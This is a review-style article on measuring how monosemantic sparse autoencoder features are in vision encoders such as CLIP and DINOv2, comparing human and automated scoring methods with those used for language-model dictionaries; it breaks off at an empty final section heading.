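# Measuring how monosemantic the features of vision dictionaries are, and comparing them with language-model dictionaries

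## Image-encoder dictionaries and what monosemantic means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It takes an activation vector, the numbers that the larger network computes at some layer, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. That set is the SAE's dictionary, and each unit of the SAE, together with its direction, is a latent. Researchers first used SAEs to interpret language models and have since applied them to image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors for use in other tasks. The two encoders that recur in this work are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without text.

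Ideally, each latent is monosemantic, meaning that it stands for one concept a person would recognise, such as parrots or a striped texture. How many latents are monosemantic depends on the SAE's input activations, its sparsity and width, and what counts as one concept.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron here is one coordinate of the encoder's own activation vector. Neurons make poor units of explanation because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own coordinate. A 1,024-dimensional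 space has room for only 1,024 exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and their overlap causes little interference when few concepts are present at once. Each neuron then responds a little to many concepts. If the hypothesis is right, the solution is to find these directions, as SAEs attempt to do.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the structural conditions that SAE builders aim for: more latents than dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions, and few latents active at a time. They argue that these conditions are at most necessary, because a dictionary can meet all of them without its directions matching human concepts. Meeting them therefore does not show that the dictionary is monosemantic. The paper also points to work in which concepts interact or occupy more than one dimension, which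 a list of single directions represents poorly.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let v be an activation vector. The encoder turns it into a list z of latent activations, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation v̂ of the original:

z = σ(W(v − b))

v̂ = Dz + b

W is a matrix with one row per latent. The vector b is a learned offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, so v̂ is simply b plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts W, D and b to minimise

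loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, S(z), grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ weights this penalty. The two terms conflict because an SAE can reconstruct its input more accurately when it uses more latents. The loss doesn't use concept labels.

The variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and uses the sum of the activations as its penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note that this also shrinks the activations that survive.
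- A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations for each input, zeroes the rest, and needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × K largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so that K is an average and a complicated input can take more than its share.
- A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. This changes only the reconstruction term, so builders can combine it with any of the other variants.

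Language-model researchers also use JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent. Bussmann and colleagues criticize these SAEs because their builders cannot set the number of active latents directly and have to search for a sparsity penalty that produces the number they want.

### L0, K, width, density and R²

Most comparisons between dictionaries rely on six quantities. The table defines them and applies them to the 1,024-dimensional layers of a large CLIP encoder, a case from Pach and colleagues with an expansion factor of 4 and K = 20.

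| Quantity | Definition | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Number of latents | 4,096 |
| Expansion factor | Width divided by the dimension of the activation vector | 4 |
| K | Number of active latents per input that a TopK-type SAE allows in training | 20 |
| L0 | Average number of latents active per input, measured after training | 19.2 to 19.9 |
| Density | L0 divided by width | About 0.5% |
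| R² | Share of the variance of the activations that the SAE reconstructs | 70.7% to 75.1% |

The ranges cover four layers and both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. L0 differs a little from K because, after training, a BatchTopK SAE uses fixed thresholds estimated from the training data instead of selecting from a batch. The gap can be larger, as in one SAE with K = 20 and an expansion factor of 64, which had a measured L0 of 25.1.

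Expansion factor is a poor substitute for width when layers differ in size. CLIP's final projection has 768 dimensions, so an expansion factor of 4 gives only 3,072 latents, and K = 20 gives a density of 0.65%. Density also affects how much of a latent's behaviour a judge sees. In the worked case, the average latent fires on about 240 of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At an expansion factor of 64, with 65,536 latents and roughly the same L0, it fires on fewer than 20. A grid of a latent's 16 top-activating images, those it responds to most strongly, therefore shows nearly all the images that activate an average latent in the wider dictionary, but only a small sample of them in the worked case.

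Nominal width can also be misleading because some latents are dead, meaning they never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in language-model SAEs trained without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

R² compares the squared reconstruction error with that of always guessing the average activation, so an R² of 75% means the error is a quarter as large. The dictionary doesn't capture that remaining quarter, so scoring its latents can't show what the quarter contains. R² also trades off against sparsity. In Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, Pach and colleagues measured an R² of 31.3% at K = 1 and 74.9% at K = 50. Even a good trade-off doesn't prove that the latents are good. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could assign a separate latent to every possible activation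 vector, which would make it perfectly sparse and give perfect reconstruction without explaining anything.

### CLS tokens and patch tokens

The versions of CLIP and DINOv2 that SAE researchers use are vision transformers, which cut an image into equal square tiles and turn each tile into a vector called a patch token. They usually add another vector, the CLS token, to gather information about the whole image. An image of 336 × 336 pixels, cut into tiles 14 pixels wide, gives 576 patch tokens and one CLS token. At every layer, an operation called attention lets each token take in information from the others.

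Pach and colleagues trained the SAEs for their monosemanticity measurements on CLS tokens, one vector per image, so each latent can only represent something about the whole image, such as its subject, setting or style. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained on patch tokens instead. Their latents can fire on one part of an image and not on the rest, so a latent can represent a beak or an area of sand, and a judge can see which patches activate it. Chiaburu and colleagues chose patch tokens because they needed a counterpart to the words in a text. To get one value per image, they take the latent's highest activation over all patches.

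The choice of token also changes what L0 counts. With K = 20, an SAE on CLS tokens describes an image with about 20 active latents. An SAE on patch tokens with the same K produces about 11,500 activations across the image's 576 patches, though many of them will belong to the same latents. Two papers can therefore both report an L0 of 20 for codes of very different size.

A patch token also carries information from other tiles, because attention has already mixed them. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) observe in *Beyond Semantics* that a latent labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur. To tell the two apart, they cropped the same image twice, with the second crop shifted by one tile, and measured how far the latent's activation map moved over the tiles that both crops shared. The maps of most latents in three CLIP encoders stayed in place, but those of a distinct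 group shifted considerably, and they interpret these latents as carrying information about the whole scene. According to earlier work they review, some patch tokens with unusually large values also hold information about the whole image, and these tokens mostly sit on uninformative background tiles and have lost much of the detail of their own tile.

Judging a latent by the tile where it is most active can mislead. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traces the activations of CLIP latents back to the tiles that caused them. One latent, named "Despair", peaked on a tile of background floor. The cause was a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the latent fired only when a frowning face also appeared. A person who looked at the brightest tile would have named the latent after the floor. Han, Kim and Kwak checked the first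 100 latents at each layer by hand and found that such mismatches were rare before layer 9 but reached about 14% at layer 22. Because the sample is small and they admit the judgement is subjective, that figure is better evidence that the problem exists in late layers than of its exact size.

### Monosemantic, interpretable, faithful

The literature uses three words for the quality of a latent, often as if they meant the same thing.

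A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one concept. Zhang and Wang (2026) stress in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that this is a property of a single latent, so a dictionary of monosemantic latents may still contain duplicates or miss concepts. They add that testing for monosemanticity requires deciding how fine-grained the concepts are. A latent that fires for all birds responds to one concept if the concept list has a single entry for birds, but to thousands if it has an entry for each species.

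A latent is interpretable if a person can name it. The name is faithful if the latent fires on inputs that fit the name and not on others. Zhang and Wang use "faithful" in a stronger sense, for an explanation that accurately reflects the model's internal computation. Most scores can test only the weaker sense.

Stevens and colleagues show that a latent can have a clear name that is wrong. They had found a CLIP latent that fires on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They then searched a DINOv2 dictionary of 24,576 latents for a counterpart, and latent 9823 fired on the Brazilian pictures. A person shown only those pictures would have called it "Brazil", but its strongest activations on ImageNet were on pictures of lamps.

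Whether latent 9823 is monosemantic is a separate question, and we cannot tell from the pictures. It may respond to one visual pattern that lamps share with those particular Brazilian scenes, a single concept that nobody has named, or it may respond to two unrelated things. A latent can also be polysemantic and still have an accurate label. Zhang and Wang imagine a language-model latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, whose behaviour the label "Socrates or Los Angeles" would predict perfectly.

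A name can also be only partly right. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" covers every case where the latent fires and many where it does not, yet it earned a high automatic score. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, warn that a latent can track an attribute only because the two occur together, or because of the background, so a name that predicts well on one collection of images can fail on another.

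Papers that measure "interpretability" therefore often measure different things. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), on vision SAEs, defines monosemantic latents as "each responding to a single human-interpretable concept", which combines two of the properties. Its main measure of interpretability is the MonoSemanticity score, an average similarity between the images that activate a latent, which can be computed without naming a concept. *Beyond Top Words* (2026), on text, calls a latent interpretable when its label predicts activations on unseen documents, which is faithfulness in the sense used here. The autointerpretability score tests the same property by having a language model guess activations from a written explanation. Klotz and colleagues measure interpretability as agreement with attributes that people have annotated in advance, so a latent for a concept missing from their list gets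 no credit, however clean it is.

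## How features of language-model dictionaries are scored

Most methods for scoring latents come from work on language models. Vision researchers later adapted these methods or compared their own results with them. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its SAE computes an activation for each latent at every token. To show what a latent responds to, researchers collect short excerpts of text and highlight the tokens that activate it. People or language models then judge the excerpts.

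### Human ratings

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported an early rating study in *Towards Monosemanticity*, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model and set aside the 460 latents that never or almost never fired. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then scored a sample of latents and neurons blind.

The rater interpreted each latent and scored it out of 14. He gave up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, and up to 3 for how specific it was. He gave up to 3 more depending on whether the next tokens that the latent makes more likely also fitted. If some did not, he could still give one of these 3 points if the misfits had clearly weaker effects than the rest.

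Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who sees only their strongest examples. To avoid this, Bricken and colleagues split each activation range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and scored each one separately. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median latent interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. Intervals of strong activation fitted the interpretations better than intervals of weak activation.

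One rater's taste can't explain a gap this wide between latents and neurons, but the score of 12 is hard to compare with results from other studies. One author did all the scoring, and the rubric has no chance level. Up to 3 of the 14 points depend on next-token predictions, which an image encoder such as DINOv2 does not make.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used human raters to compare JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs also use a threshold to decide which latents take part in the reconstruction. The SAEs had about 131,000 latents each and came from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Five raters each saw one latent from each of 81 SAEs, in random order, with examples from the latent's whole activation range. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was mostly monosemantic. The 405 answers had similar distributions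 for all three types, and *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) described the result as "little discernible difference".

That finding can rule out a large advantage for one type of SAE, but not a modest one. If the SAEs divide evenly among the types, each type received 135 ratings, so few that the study could miss a gap of about ten percentage points between two types.

### Explain, then simulate

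Hand rating does not scale to dictionaries with millions of latents. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated it at OpenAI, originally for neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model under study, here GPT-2 XL, on 50,000 excerpts, and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
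2. Give these excerpts and their activations to a larger model, the explainer, which writes a short explanation. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4.
3. Give the explanation, without the activations, to a simulator, again GPT-4, which predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token of an evaluation text.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

The result is the autointerpretability score (AIS), also called the simulation score. It runs from −1 to 1, and an uninformative explanation scores about 0.

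Scores depend heavily on the evaluation text. A neuron or latent that rarely fires may not fire at all in a small random sample, which leaves nothing to correlate. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, from a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts. On this mixture, neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, while directions the researchers had optimised to be easy to explain averaged 0.718.

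A short calculation shows how the mixture raises the score. Suppose that a share p of the tokens activate the latent, with mean strength m and standard deviation s, and that the simulator knows exactly which tokens these are but nothing about their strength. Its correlation r with the true activations then satisfies

r² = (1 − p)m² / ((1 − p)m² + s²)

When p is 0.1 and the active tokens all come from the top of the range, so that s is a fifth of m, r is 0.98. With the same p and an equally good simulator, r drops to 0.85 if the active tokens' strengths spread evenly from zero to the maximum, which makes s about 0.58m.

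*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the procedure to SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and tested whether the sampling was responsible for the high scores. Scores on random excerpts alone were significantly lower than top-and-random scores, but the SAE latents still beat the baseline directions, especially in early layers. Cost limited such early comparisons, and *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, covered only 40 to 150 features per dictionary.

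Later researchers changed other parts of the recipe and often kept the name:

- Bricken and colleagues used a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values. They computed it over 540 predictions per latent, took half of the excerpts from across the activation range, and corrected for the oversampling. When the simulator predicted the same value everywhere, they counted the score as zero.
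- Rajamanoharan and colleagues rounded activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and had Gemini Flash, a Google model, simulate the same excerpts that it had used to write the explanation. Their score therefore does not test whether an explanation holds for new text.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored 1,000 latents in each of 154 SAEs. The mean correlations differed slightly between SAE types, but correlations varied far more between latents within a type. An SAE with random weights scored much lower but still clearly above zero, so a correlation of 0 is not a sufficient baseline.

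*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports mean simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the collection of text, for roughly 250 latents of Pythia-160M. These scores are higher than the 0.147 for GPT-2 XL neurons, but the difference does not measure how much SAEs improve on neurons, because the model, the explainer and the sampling all differ.

An explanation that is too broad can also get a high simulation score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains that simulation scoring favours recall, the share of true activations that an explanation covers, over precision, the share of its predictions that are right. This is why "the word stop" scored highly for the "don't stop" latent. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the GPT-4 explanations by checking whether each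 neuron fires on all the texts that fit its explanation and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described in their explanations.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, kept the explanation but replaced the simulation with yes-or-no questions. They argue that because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, an explanation mainly needs to distinguish the excerpts that activate it from those that do not.

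In detection, the judge reads an explanation and an excerpt and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some of the excerpt's tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. An explanation that names the right words but the wrong context can pass fuzzing and do worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend running both.

For their main comparisons, they had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, explain each latent from 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each. They scored each explanation on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 non-activating excerpts. Guessing gives 0.5 on such a balanced set. For eight latents that the researchers did not select by score, detection scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.95 and fuzzing scores from 0.56 to 0.88.

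Explanations written from only the strongest excerpts were precise but missed much of the weaker activity. An evaluation that also uses only the strongest excerpts would not reveal this failure.

Detection and fuzzing are also much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $590 with detection, $680 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation.

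Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 excerpts, on a four-point scale. Fuzzing had the highest Spearman correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. All three scores broadly agree with the human ratings but still misrank many individual latents.

A balanced test is also easier than real text. According to Paulo and colleagues, each latent activates in under 0.01% of contexts. If one excerpt in 10,000 is activating, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both activating and non-activating excerpts would flag about 1,100 excerpts for every one it flagged correctly. An explanation can therefore be far too broad and still get a detection score of 0.9.

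A low score does not always mean that a latent is polysemantic, either. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of 0.6. No simple description fits the text that activates it, but when it is active the model tends to produce words about reputation. None of the scores above measures this kind of effect on the model's output.

### Judging without an explanation

A latent can score poorly on any of these methods because it is muddled or, even if the latent is clear, because its explanation is poor. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) remove the explanation and count a latent as interpretable if a person can learn from examples to recognise what activates it, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

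Their main method is an intruder test, in which a judge sees five 32-token excerpts and tries to pick the one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it with similar strength, because they come from the same tenth of its activation distribution. The intruder activates other latents, and randomly chosen tokens in it are highlighted so that the highlighting does not reveal which excerpt it is. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

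The two authors took the test themselves on 56 latents from four TopK SAEs (K = 32) trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time on the most strongly activating excerpts. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model, took the same test. Its accuracy per latent had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy, although it mostly scored latents as less interpretable than the people did. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Llama 3.1 8B matched the people less closely, with a correlation of 0.64, and was right only 27% of the time.

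These figures are encouraging but rest on little data. The two human judges saw only 10 to 20 tests per latent, so the measured accuracy of a latent whose true accuracy is 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Both judges co-wrote the study, and outsiders might do worse.

In a variant, Paulo and Belrose used five excerpts that all activated the latent, with the intruder activating it at a different strength from the other four. If a latent stood for one concept that is either present or absent, strong and weak excerpts would look alike and accuracy would stay near chance, which is 20%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when it had to find a very weak excerpt among very strong ones, but did no better than chance when the other four excerpts were weak. They conclude that most latents are not both monosemantic and either on or off. Some may represent a matter of degree, and others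 may respond to different things at different strengths.

Their other method, example embedding scoring, needs no language model as a judge. A small text encoder turns each excerpt into a vector. For a new excerpt q, the score is

Δ(q) = average similarity of q to activating excerpts − average similarity of q to non-activating excerpts

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the latent's excerpts share a topic, Δ tends to be higher for activating excerpts than for others. The method reports an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. Chance is 0.5.

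Results were close to chance except for the strongest tenth of activations, where they ranged from 0.64 to 0.70. The Pearson correlation with human intruder accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the encoder attends to the excerpt as a whole and ignores the highlighted tokens. This method is the closest text equivalent of the similarity scores for images. Its weakness may be specific to text, where one word in a passage can be all that matters.

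### How far the scores repeat

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a latent keeps the same simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores when researchers change details that should not matter. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger open model, and varied the collection of text, the random draw of activating excerpts, the explainer, and the wording of the explanation. Purity measures whether a latent's strongest activations fall only on text that fits the explanation.

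Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 when every latent keeps its score and about 0 when the differences are noise. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
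| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Simulation and purity scores did not consistently distinguish between latents, even when new excerpts were drawn from the same collection. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Low agreement across collections is easier to explain, because a latent for program code may behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also shifted between two collections of general web text, where that explanation is weak.

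Averages over many latents are more stable because much of the noise cancels. Mean detection on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. But the mean simulation score varied by 0.14, which is large compared with the differences between SAE types. Those differences were mostly small and changed direction from one score to another. In every case, the choices in the scoring pipeline together accounted for more variance than the type of SAE. The study used one scoring model and one layer per language model, so it probably leaves out some sources of variation.

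Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but van der Ben and colleagues found it the least reliable score overall, and even rewording the explanation changed it. The two studies used different models and samples, so both results may be right. A fuzzing score is still hard to trust without a repeat measurement.

### Sparsity and width

Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents score higher, and that SAEs of any size score far above neurons, even when only the few most active neurons at each token are counted. Some of the gain from adding latents is probably real, since a wider dictionary can split a broad latent into narrower ones that are easier to describe.

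Larger SAEs may score higher partly because of how the test works. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with between 16,000 and 524,000 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of roughly 50. The average latent fires on about 0.3% of tokens in the smallest SAE and 0.01% in the largest. Few random excerpts resemble the text that activates such a rare latent, so a judge can easily reject them even if the explanation is imprecise. Paulo and colleagues say that the choice of non-activating examples needs more work.

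Rare latents can also drop out before they are scored. In 10 million tokens of text, 30% of the latents in a Gemma SAE with 131,000 latents fired 200 times or fewer, compared with about 10% in an SAE with 16,000. The missing latents may be less interpretable than average, as Bricken and colleagues noted informally that almost none of their very rare latents were interpretable, while almost all of the others were. A wider SAE could therefore have a higher average score partly because more of its rare latents were left out.

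There is less evidence on L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs at five or six sparsity levels per setting but pooled the levels in their results. Van der Ben and colleagues used K = 160 for their BatchTopK SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose used only K = 32. None of these studies separates the effect of L0 from the effects of model and scoring method, so they do not show whether sparser language-model dictionaries score better at a fixed width.

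### Reading one scale against another

The table gathers the scales and some typical values. Each row comes from a different set-up, so the rows do not rank the methods.

| Method | Scale | Chance | Latents judged | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric (Bricken and colleagues) | 0 to 14 | Not defined | 162, including neurons | Median 12 for latent intervals, 0 for neurons |
| Yes/Maybe/No (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | Three categories | Not defined | 405 | Similar for all SAE types |
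| Simulation (van der Ben and colleagues) | −1 to 1 | 0 | About 250 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Detection (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | About 250 | 0.66 to 0.69 |
| Fuzzing (Paulo and colleagues) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| Intruder test (Paulo and Belrose) | 0% to 100% | 20% | 56 | 65% for people |
| Example embedding (Paulo and Belrose) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 56 | Near 0.5, up to 0.70 for the strongest activations |

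A score of 0.65 would be a moderate correlation in simulation, a weak result in detection, and the human average in the intruder test. Correcting for chance makes the scores a little easier to compare. The intruder average of 65% is 56% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and a detection score of 0.67 is 34% of the way. But the tasks still differ. The intruder judge compares examples side by side, without an explanation, and has to reject text that activates other latents, while the detection judge relies on a written explanation and mostly has to reject random text.

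One score cannot be reliably converted into another. Paulo and Belrose ran several methods on the same 56 latents and found a correlation of only 0.50 between detection scores and human accuracy on the intruder test. Detection scores therefore account for about a quarter of the variance in human accuracy, which means many latents that score well on one test score poorly on the other.

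## Asking people to judge image features

Researchers collect human judgements of image features either to compare dictionaries directly or to check an automatic score that they then apply to thousands of latents nobody has looked at. Either way, the result depends on which images the raters see and what question they answer. Few human studies have covered vision SAEs, so many of the tested designs come from work on neurons. Below, "unit" means either a neuron or a latent.

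### Choosing what raters see

Most vision studies show raters only the top-activating images, which can make a polysemantic unit look monosemantic. At a density of 0.65%, the average latent fires on roughly 8,300 of the 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set, so a grid of the 16 strongest shows only 0.2% of the images that activate it. If the latent fires strongly on koalas and weakly on anything grey and furry, the raters will see only koalas. To test the whole range, researchers can sort the activating images into bands by strength and fill a separate grid from each band, as Bricken and colleagues did with text. Using four bands takes four times as many ratings.

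The number of images also affects what raters can notice. If a tenth of a latent's strongly activating images show a second, unrelated concept, a random selection of 9 of these images would miss that concept 39% of the time, compared with 19% for 16 images and 12% for 20. Larger grids are harder to fill for rare latents, whose lower-ranked images may barely activate them. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, had this problem with a medical collection of only 2,533 test images. They reduced their sets from 30 images to 20 and checked that the twentieth image still reached, on average, more than 40% of the neuron's maximum activation. Any study with a fixed grid size could easily run and report this check.

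Raters have to see the whole image to judge a latent trained on CLS tokens, but for one trained on patch tokens, researchers can also show where it fires. Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the region that an attribution method marked as relevant to the neuron and darkened the irrelevant parts left in the crop. The attribution method did not work on vision transformers, so there they used enlarged maps of the token activations. Cropping removes distracting background but can also remove the cause of the activation, as it would have done for the "Despair" latent, whose strongest tile showed bare floor. Showing the whole image with the active tiles outlined is safer. If the task includes images that do not activate the latent, these need outlines too, or raters can pick them out by the missing outlines.

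Researchers also have to decide what to do with latents that rarely or never fire. In one analysis, Pach and colleagues left out 10 of 12,288 latents because they activated on fewer than 16 images. They could fill nearly every grid because they searched the full training set. The same rule would exclude more latents on the 50,000 validation images. Exclusions can change the results considerably. If 1,000 of 4,096 latents are dead and raters find 80% of the others clear, the dictionary scores 80% when the dead latents are excluded but only about 60% when they are counted as unclear. A study therefore needs to report how many latents it dropped and the rule it used.

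### Choosing the more focused of two grids

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* includes the main human study of vision SAE latents. Pach and colleagues used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to test whether people agree with the MonoSemanticity score (MS). MS is the average similarity between a unit's images, weighted by how strongly the images activate the unit.

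Each of the 1,000 questions showed two grids, each with the 16 ImageNet training images that most strongly activated one unit. Raters answered "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" by choosing set A or set B. Three people answered each question, and the majority decided the result. The 71 raters gave between 1 and 205 answers each, with a median of 24. They earned $0.02 per answer, so the 3,000 answers cost about $60.

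The researchers drew the units at random from four sources:

- the neurons in the last layer of a large CLIP encoder
- a BatchTopK SAE trained on that layer
- a Matryoshka SAE trained on that layer
- a BatchTopK SAE trained on the last layer of SigLIP, another encoder that learned from images and captions

All three SAEs had an expansion factor of 4 and K = 20. Pach and colleagues balanced the pairs so that small, medium and large differences in MS were well represented. They counted a pair as an agreement when the majority chose the unit with the higher MS.

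Two versions of the paper report different results. The version in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings gives 82.8% agreement overall, rising from 56.6% for gaps in MS below 0.1 to 100% for gaps between 0.8 and 0.9. The preprint gives 79.0% overall, rising from 55.7% to 93.5% for the same gaps. The proceedings version appears to be the later one, because it describes the study's data as released, while the preprint describes the release as still to come. The preprint's appendix is also closer to the proceedings figures than its main text is. The table below reproduces the appendix's breakdown and adds a last column with a margin of error calculated from the number of pairs.

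| Gap in MS | Pairs | Raters agree with MS | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | ±9 points |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% | ±8 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | ±8 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% | ±7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | ±7 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% | ±5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | ±4 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% | ±4 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | at least 95% |

The margins treat the pairs as independent, which is doubtful for the widest gaps. The highest MS was 0.78 in the CLIP layer's BatchTopK SAE and 0.89 in its Matryoshka SAE. Unless the SigLIP SAE had many high-scoring latents, the 63 pairs in the last row probably reuse a few latents.

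People clearly agree with MS when the gap is large, but for gaps below 0.1 their agreement is compatible with chance. This limits how finely MS can rank latents, since most latents in a dictionary have similar scores. The 82.8% agreement applies if all gaps between 0 and 0.9 are equally common. But in the Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's last layer, MS has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19. If differences between random pairs of latents are roughly normal, more than half of the gaps are below 0.2. Reweighting the rows of the table to match this distribution gives an agreement of about 69%.

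The choice of judge encoder, the model that supplies the similarities, made little difference. Scores from DINOv2 and from a smaller CLIP model each agreed with the raters on about 81% of the 1,000 pairs.

Mechanical Turk workers have an incentive to hurry, and Pach and colleagues describe no practice rounds, control questions or rules for excluding careless raters. But the easy pairs, those with the widest gap, provide a rough check on carelessness. If the majority was right on all 63 of them, individual raters were probably right on at least 87% of such pairs, so most raters must have been looking at the pictures.

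The released benchmark contains the 1,000 pairs with their majority answers and both sets of MS values, the 16 images for each unit, and each unit's activations on all 50,000 validation images, so anyone can test a new score against the same human choices. However, all the units come from final layers. Pach and colleagues also used MS to balance the pairs, so the benchmark does not show how often a new score would agree with people on randomly chosen pairs.

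### What the choice between grids does not test

A forced choice ranks two grids but doesn't measure how good either one is. Raters have to pick one even when both are a jumble or both are perfectly clear. Their agreement with MS therefore doesn't show what fraction of a dictionary is monosemantic, or what value of MS would be good enough.

Raters did not have to name the concept, so two people who chose the same grid of sixteen photographs may have had different concepts in mind, such as a shared subject, colour scheme or camera angle. The study also gives no evidence about whether a name based on the grid would predict how the latent behaves on other images.

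The raters saw grids of only the 16 training images that activated each feature most strongly, while MS used activations on the validation set, including weaker ones. Some disagreements between the raters and MS may reflect this difference rather than a fault in either.

The wording of the question also favours the score, because raters had to find the set that "looks more similar" and MS measures similarity. Strong agreement is good evidence that similarity as measured with DINOv2 matches people's judgments of similarity, but weaker evidence that either captures monosemanticity. The varied images that activate Stevens and colleagues' Brazil latent would probably look less similar and less focused than a grid of koala close-ups, even though a person could describe that latent with a single word.

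### Finding the odd set and counting themes

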